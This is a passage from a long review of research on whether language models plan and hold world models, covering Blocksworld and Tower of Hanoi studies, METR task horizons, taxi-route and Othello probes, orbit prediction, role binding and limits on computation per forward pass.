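When the names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer problems, GPT-5 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Familiar names therefore help all three models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, relies on them very little. It also wrote substantially more reasoning on disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It seems to make up for the missing names by working through more of the problem in writing.

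A model might also recognise a disguised domain from its structure and use what it already knows about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have reduced the number of problems it solved much more in the domains it didn't recognise. It solved seven fewer in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

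This is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can work from stated rules without relying on the meaning of the words. Small differences between scores are weaker evidence, because each model had only one attempt. The earlier Gemini 3 Pro even solved more Blocksworld problems with the disguise (39) than without it (35).

Solving a large Blocksworld problem doesn't necessarily require much search, however. Corrêa and colleagues found that the Gemini models often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This strategy always works, and the model can choose each move without considering many alternatives. The difficult part is keeping track of hundreds of blocks without a mistake.

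### Are the plans as short as possible?

The strategy of putting every block on the table wastes moves, so a model that relies on it should produce plans that are too long. Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro. They used Blocksworld problems that have a simple formula for the shortest solution. The goal was to build one new tower from a set $T$ of target blocks, each buried in a different tower. If $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, the shortest plan has

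$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2\,(|T|-1)$$

steps. Every block in the way costs two steps, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Every target except the lowest costs two more, to pick it up and stack it. In one of their examples, the model had to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks covered the first and three covered the second, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps.

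Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. The planner LAMA failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans on problems with about 25 or more target blocks. A second planner, which guarantees the shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

Some of the paper's results are too weak to support the abstract's claim that the model follows the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". In the series that increased the number of targets, about 58% of the model's plans were valid, but only 21% were valid and as short as possible, which is little more than a third of the valid plans. When each tower contained two targets, so that the model could no longer deal with every tower separately, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. Valid plans were then typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

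Gemini 3 Pro therefore doesn't just clear every tower, since it could not have found any of the shortest plans that way. But it does best when a problem splits into independent parts. Conventional planners don't detect such splits and search through combinations of moves across all the towers, which helps explain why the model could outperform them here.

Bohnet and colleagues also described the same problems without any reference to blocks, as changes to a network of nodes and links. The model could still find shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently above 150. Like Corrêa and colleagues' results with disguised problems, this suggests that familiar descriptions help but are not essential.

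### Weaker results from smaller models

Success at this level is still limited to the strongest models. Armony and colleagues tested eight models between June and September 2026 on Blocksworld, lifts, logistics and satellite observation, with four styles of prompt. The four large commercial models produced valid plans in 41% to 54% of cases, and the four open models, with 8 to 26 billion parameters, did so in 5% to 11%. These percentages exclude about a third of all attempts, in which the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the software couldn't read as a plan.

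Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46% in these tests but 68% on Corrêa and colleagues' standard problems, even though many of those were far larger. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Averaged over all eight models, 58% of plans were valid when the prompt used PDDL and included an example, compared with 16% when it described the problem in English without an example. Corrêa and colleagues always used PDDL and examples. A model's score therefore depends on both how well it understands the problem description and how well it plans.

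Armony and colleagues found little sign that models keep track of the state when they fail. In 58% of invalid plans, the first action broke the rules. Other plans followed every rule without reaching the goal. On satellite problems, asking models to write out the state after each action led to plans that could be carried out 96% of the time, but only 17% of plans reached the goal. Writing out the state mainly helped models obey preconditions, which is a separate ability from choosing useful actions.

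The errors models make have changed. Armony and colleagues tried to repair invalid plans automatically by reordering actions and swapping object names. On the shortest Blocksworld and logistics problems, these repairs raised the number of valid plans by 27.6% for models tested in 2025, but by only 11.1% for those tested in 2026. The older models seem to have more often reproduced a plan for a different problem, which swapping names could fix.

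### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, before most of these results, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 disks need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but its accuracy collapsed at about 8.

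As the puzzles grew, models wrote more reasoning up to a point, then began to write less, even though most were well below their length limits. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

#### Too long to write, or impossible to solve

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models were running out of room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out a Tower of Hanoi solution for more than 12 or 13 disks, and the original experiments included larger puzzles. Models sometimes described the pattern and wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and the scoring counted these answers as failures.

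His other objection was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had used such cases and marked every model as failing them.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models knew the method. But the program is a standard programming exercise, so they may have recalled it, and they could write it without keeping track of where the disks are.

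In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with more than 12 disks and those with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the collapse comes at much smaller sizes. Lawsen estimates that a solution for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models' first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that most collapses came well before the output limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, but this doesn't explain an illegal move near the start.

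#### Retesting the puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and began each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed with about 8 disks or more. Two copies of it working in dialogue did worse, struggling from 4 disks. They usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

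Results on River Crossing changed greatly when every puzzle tested had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which requires up to 200 correct moves. It had much more difficulty with 4 and 5 pairs and a boat for three. A larger boat lets the solver repeat one simple pattern, while a boat for three leaves very few safe moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

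Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but limits on output length don't explain the failures at 8 disks. Accumulated errors might explain some of them. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has only about an 8% chance of making all 255 moves correctly, whether it writes them all at once or a few at a time. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed without random sampling, but this doesn't rule out accumulated errors, since a model can make mistakes without random sampling too.

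A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. It seems to have become less careful, or less able to follow the method, as the puzzle grew.

Tower of Hanoi also tests whether a solver can carry out a long routine accurately, which is narrower than planning. A solver who knows the method never has to choose between moves, so failure shows that the model couldn't follow the routine to the end without error. A person who can explain the method might also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, particularly without disks to look at.

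Later results make it unlikely that reasoning models generally collapse after one or two hundred moves. Corrêa and colleagues checked several plans of more than 200 steps from different models, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5 for moving lift passengers. DeepSeek-R1, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested, solved 19 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in the new tests. The failures Shojaee and colleagues found were therefore not a fixed limit on reasoning models, though newer models may still fail at Tower of Hanoi, which Corrêa and colleagues didn't test.

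### What the model does and what the text does

The models wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving these plans, so none of the plans came from a single forward pass. Bohnet and colleagues measured how the amount of reasoning grew with problem size. When Gemini 3 Pro succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, across a wide range of problem sizes. It failed most often where it used the most tokens.

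They interpret the steady ratio as a sign that the model works through the problem step by step, using the text as working memory. Summaries of its reasoning fit this account. To free block 3, the model listed the seven blocks above it in order, then did the same for block 16, and only then wrote the plan. A simpler explanation is that the model might have drafted the whole plan several times, which could also account for 47 tokens per step if an action takes roughly ten tokens to write. In either case, it wrote down its intermediate results.

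Shojaee and colleagues found more direct evidence that writing matters by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the version without extended reasoning did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the version with it did clearly better, even when the other version could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. Both versions failed on the hardest puzzles.

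Written reasoning also weakens Kambhampati's objection that models spend constant time on each token, because a model that writes 47 tokens for every step of a plan spends more time on a longer plan.

A model that reasons in writing still has to do some of the computation in its hidden states. Bohnet and colleagues' prompts listed the facts about the blocks in random order. To write which block was on top of block 34, Gemini 3 Pro had to use its hidden states to find one line among dozens. It also had to use them to decide which block to trace next. Each of these steps is a short computation like those in the two-step questions, and writing down the result lets the model start the next step from there.

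These problems have a similar structure to the path-star task, with the table as the start point and each tower as an arm. Models that had to answer immediately could rarely find the right arm if it was more than a few steps long. With written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could trace dozens of towers. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model may also represent a tower's blocks as close together, as in the memorised graphs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied, which would make each lookup easier. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the hidden states. Their results are therefore evidence of what the model can do when it reasons in writing, but provide little evidence of how far ahead it looks within a single pass.

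### Longer tasks outside puzzles

The same way of working now lets models complete much longer practical tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures this on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

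In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, The Decoder reported that month, put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure shows only that the model had reached the top of the scale.

Even a reliable figure would not mean that a model can do everything a professional does in that time. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times don't know the project beforehand. Models do worse on messier tasks, and when someone judges the overall quality of their work instead of running automatic tests. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On those that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

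These tasks differ from the planning puzzles because the models can use tools. A typical long task is to find the faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody could plan the whole task at the start, so the model has to write a step, carry it out, read the result and revise its plan. Its success therefore depends on feedback from the tools as well as on its written reasoning.

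## Correct answers without a correct model: street maps, orbits and definitions

Language models can now solve long planning puzzles and complete software tasks that take people hours, but a correct result doesn't show how a model reached it. A taxi driver who has memorised a route can deliver a passenger on time, but if a street on the route closes, only a driver who knows the city can work out another way. Researchers say a neural network has a world model if it represents how a domain works in a way that lets it answer correctly in new situations.

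Understanding therefore adds reliability on questions that nobody has practised. Researchers can test for it in three ways:

- Consistency: equivalent questions should get equivalent answers. Two routes that end at the same corner leave a driver with the same streets to choose from.
- Transfer: someone who understands a rule can still use it when the conditions or the task change.
- Agreement between explanation and use: someone who can state a rule correctly should also apply it correctly.

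People sometimes fail each of these tests. They get lost in cities they know well and break grammatical rules they could explain. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, and how often a model fails and under what conditions matter more.

### Can text alone give a model meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, however fluent it becomes. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Training text contains the words but not the intentions or the things they are about, so in their view a model can't learn the relation from it.

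They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the islander meets an angry bear and asks how to use some sticks in self-defence, it has no useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

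The main reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, not in a direct link to an object. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued this in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). People understand the word "unicorn", for example, although nobody has seen one. Text also reflects the world its writers live in, so a model that learns to predict text could learn that a sharpened stick can hurt a bear.

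Language models now give sensible answers to requests like the islander's. This counts against the prediction that text can't support useful advice about a new situation, although the models were trained on far more than two islanders' conversations. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition, because if meaning requires a link to real intentions or objects, good answers alone can't show that a model has one. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a model trained only on sequences of symbols learns the structure of whatever produced them.

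### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points from records of real rides. They trained the models on sequences that each gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions for the turns in between, without giving them the map.

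The models were small and were trained only on routes. The first, with 89 million parameters, was trained on the shortest route for each ride. The other two had 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on routes that were the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and the other on random walks through the streets.

All three models did well on ordinary tests. They gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the models' hidden states.

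Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can pass such tests even if it has learned little. They imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested consistency over longer sequences. If $q(s)$ is the state that a sequence $s$ leads to, and $L(s)$ is the set of valid ways to continue it, then

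$$q(s_1)=q(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1)=L(s_2)$$

For taxi rides, the state is the current intersection and the destination. A model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same state. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

They also forced the models to take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides with valid directions, and a consistency score that would be 1 for a perfect map.

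| Routes in training | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 0.50 |

The models trained on efficient routes failed as soon as they had to leave one. The random-walk model handled frequent detours but still scored poorly on consistency. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

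#### An accurate map, but an unreliable sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's hidden states at each intersection $v$ and subtracted the overall average to get a direction $u_v$ for that intersection. These directions identified the current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

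To check that the model uses this information, they edited its hidden state so that the taxi seemed to be at intersection $T$ instead of $X$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + 1.5\,(u_T - u_X)$$

Both intersections were one move from the destination, but the correct move was different for each. In 200 sampled cases, the edited model chose the move that was correct from $T$ 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

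The model also represents the streets that connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the hidden-state direction for an intersection and gave the model a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection strengthened more than any other for 76.6% of streets. Another part of the hidden state represents the compass bearing of the destination. When they removed this part, the model still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

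The model goes wrong because it has to fit thousands of intersections into a small part of its hidden state, where the directions representing them overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the direction for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. This happens most on long rides, while the taxi is still far from its destination. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map started 32 moves away.

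When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of such rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the consistency score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on rides with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%. This was only a partial repair, but it is good evidence that many errors came from losing track of position. The original check couldn't detect this because it used random errors, and the model's own errors aren't random.

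The original conclusion still holds for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the model trained with simulated traffic. The earlier probe was over 90% accurate on both, but that figure covers all positions in the test rides, so busy intersections may have raised it. The training data probably explain much of the difference from the random-walk model, because random walks include wrong turns and ways back from them, which the shortest routes leave out.

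The shape of the network also affects performance. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues retrained the random-walk model with 48 narrow layers and 88 million parameters. Adding layers helped substantially more than widening them, which made almost no difference. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, a model of this shape completed 77.5% of rides with frequent detours, compared with 63% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

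### Boards inside Othello-playing models

The best-known evidence that a sequence model can learn the structure behind its data comes from Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8-by-8 board and turn over each other's tiles. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves alone. Their probes recovered the contents of the board from the model's hidden states. When they changed the hidden states to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that linear probes work well if they label each tile as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour.

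As with the taxi models, success depended on the training data. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested two models from this research. The one trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship model also usually didn't treat different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board.

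Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. If a model thinks of a game in terms of its board, it should do the same when it learns something new about the game. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They then measured how often the model gave the same answer to two move sequences, $x_i$ and $x_j$, that produce the same board $\phi$:

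$$\Pr\big[\hat m(x_i)=\hat m(x_j)\;\big|\;\phi(x_i)=\phi(x_j)\big]$$

Here $\hat m$ is the model after fine-tuning. They rescaled the result so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect consistency. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, the same as one that started from random parameters, so learning the game had not made it more likely to base its predictions on the board.

The models instead tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to write out the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token training explains this, since it rewards a model for distinguishing two boards only if the difference affects what comes next.

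Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model, which represents intersections with the same exits by similar directions. They think this helps the model, because its next turn is still legal if it confuses two such intersections. A model can therefore group states by legal moves and still have an accurate map. The Othello results are also compatible, because a model can represent a board well enough to choose moves from it without using that representation to learn an unrelated task.

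### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where planets would be but not why they moved that way. Isaac Newton explained the same orbits by a force that also applies to many other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study examined whether a transformer would get from predicting orbits to the force behind them.

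They trained a model with 109 million parameters from scratch on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict forces, giving it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched the model's force predictions. Five separate samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance between the bodies. When the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a simple comparison method, the software recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

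A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the model might have failed because it couldn't infer the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got nearly identical results. This is strong evidence that the model had not learned a single law it could apply to new tasks.

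#### Did the format of the data cause the failure?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the layout of space only roughly, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Gravitational force depends on distance, so the model couldn't work it out without judging distance accurately.

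They also argue that the model had access to too much of the past. With hundreds of earlier positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Newton's approach needs only the last two positions, since over a short interval $\Delta t$ the next one is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

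where $M$ is the mass of the sun. The last term comes from gravity. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs to make it more stable. They report that it learned to fit ellipses when it could attend to a long history, and came to represent Newtonian forces when it could attend only to the recent past.

If so, the failure comes from a particular set-up and not from transformers in general. But Liu and colleagues restricted the model to recent positions because they knew that, under Newton's laws, a planet's next position can be predicted from its recent ones. Someone investigating an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces in the hidden states, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model could use forces in a new task. A network can represent something accurately and still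 use it unreliably, as the taxi model did.

A model that fits ellipses to orbits also has a correct description for predicting where a planet will be, though not for calculating the force on it. Whether it has the right world model depends on which questions it has to answer.

### Do large general models have the same problem?

The taxi, Othello and orbit models each learned one domain from scratch, so large general-purpose models may not fail in the same way. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The descriptions "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" both allow only the same single arrangement, so a consistent solver should accept the same further statements after either.

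GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its consistency score was 0.21. The highest score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. Low scores may partly reflect an unfamiliar task, because the consistency test, unlike ordinary puzzle solving, requires a model to judge which further statements are possible.

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they explain. A model might correctly say that the first line of an ABAB poem rhymes with the third, then complete such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. They counted cases in which a model defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it, and they describe this failure, which they call potemkin understanding, as pervasive. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine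 the Great.

An examiner asks a person a few questions and infers a wider ability from the answers, because people who can explain a concept can usually use it. If models don't share this pattern, the same score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's. An occasional mistake in applying a definition shows that examiners have to test explanation and use separately, not that the model has no grasp of the concept.

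Neither study shows how often the strongest models of 2026 make such errors, because the seating-puzzle study tested no model newer than Llama 3 and the definition study dates from June 2025. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised planning puzzles as ordinary ones, so it handles equivalent problems much more consistently than earlier models did. But Lepori and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form a representation from the text in their prompt and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

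#### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues found a different mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large general model, between the method it described and the method it used. When it added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another calculated that the last digit must be 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

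Here the model's answer is right, and its explanation describes a valid way to add, but not the way the model did it. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and to calculate by predicting the answers to sums. Nothing in that training requires its explanation to match how it calculates.

This is therefore a reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning, but not its ability to add. The last-digit features even show some transfer, since they were also active when the model had to work out the year a numbered journal volume appeared, a calculation the text doesn't present as a sum.

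### Keeping track of who did what

Applying a rule to a new case often means keeping track of which thing plays which role. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that only added up a vector for each word would represent them identically. Psychologists call linking each item to its role the binding problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that large language models solve this problem systematically.

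They tested whether one equation could describe a model's hidden states. It gives each word a vector $f_i$ and each role, such as subject or object, a vector $r_i$:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

$\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The sum of these products differs between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" because "cats" combines with a different role in each. $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into the format of the model's hidden states.

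The most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open general-purpose model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to the model's hidden states, then replaced those states with the equation's output at every layer, except for the fixed wording of the prompts. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The equation worked best when each token's hidden state also included information about earlier words and their task-specific roles.

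They could also move a word to a new role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives this way succeeded 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

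A model could still store "polite describing the subject" as one indivisible item. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation again without certain combinations of word and role, then tested it on examples that contained them. If the model stored each combination separately, the other examples would not help the equation predict the missing ones. With $n$ missing combinations, it could at best put the leftover words in random order, which would be right $1/n!$ of the time. The equation did substantially better than this on every task except arithmetic when several combinations were missing.

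This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS represents words and roles as separate parts that it can recombine, and McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in six other language models. But the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and the sentences and problems followed a limited set of patterns. The equation describes the form of the hidden states without explaining how the network produces them. It is also approximate, since about one edit in ten failed.

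Structured hidden states don't guarantee that a model can handle new combinations either. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-organised representations only for the combinations it has encountered. Similarly, in the two-step questions, a small model could use a fact as the second step only if it had been trained to use that fact in that position. McCoy and colleagues withheld combinations from their equation, not from GPT-OSS's training, so their results don't show how the model would handle a word in a role that was new for that word.

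## Giving models more computation before they answer

When a language model answers a chain of questions without writing out its reasoning, it seems to run out of layers before it reaches the end. Writing out the reasoning avoids this, but it takes time and can use tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to let a model compute more before it answers. More computation doesn't fix every failure, though. GPT-2 Large had enough layers to search a small path-star graph, but standard training didn't teach it to look ahead. The taxi models trained on efficient routes failed because they had no reliable map of Manhattan.

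### Counting the steps

A model with 60 layers runs them one after another before it produces its first token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, each token can depend on the one before, so the longest chain of computation can reach about 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 layers. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen the chain in this way, because the model processes the extra positions in parallel through the same 60 layers.

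Layers are a rough unit, because some designs do more computation per layer than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path through it. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, since the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token.

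For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of a hidden state and $S$ the number of tokens in the text. A 60-layer model with hidden states of 8,192 numbers, reading 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only one operation per layer. These figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer circuit might do the same work in fewer steps. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in writing with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

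### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have studied what transformers can compute when the input gets longer but the number of layers stays the same. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without writing anything before the answer in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input, and the number of gates grows only moderately with the input's length. Such circuits can multiply long numbers, but most theorists believe that they can't keep track of a long series of changes in which each depends on the last. For example, if someone keeps rearranging five cups, such a circuit probably can't work out where every cup ends up once the series is long enough.

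Written steps remove this limit if the model can write enough of them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. For the five cups, the number of tokens only has to grow in proportion to the number of rearrangements. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) describes a related result by Feng and colleagues (2023), who showed that written steps let transformers solve problems that would be intractable with a fixed number of layers.

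A few written steps may not be enough for some problems. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, such as 10 steps for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, the model still can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections, assuming a widely held conjecture is right. When the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

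Planning is also among the problems that seem to need many sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 proof about choosing actions when their results are partly random. Under standard conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general, so they expect a model of limited depth to struggle to do a lot of planning in a single forward pass.

The theorems depend on how precisely the model is assumed to store numbers. The limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so sixty layers may be enough for a prompt of ordinary length. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Qwen3-32B has dozens of layers, yet fine-tuning didn't teach it to search a path-star graph six steps deep, and adding layers to a small transformer didn't help either. A model that writes 1,000 tokens may also use them only to repeat itself or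 to justify an answer it had already reached.

The proposed remedies add different things to a model, so they help with different failures. The table compares them for a model with 60 layers. It leaves out multi-token prediction, which is a change to training meant to teach look-ahead and doesn't add computation before the answer.

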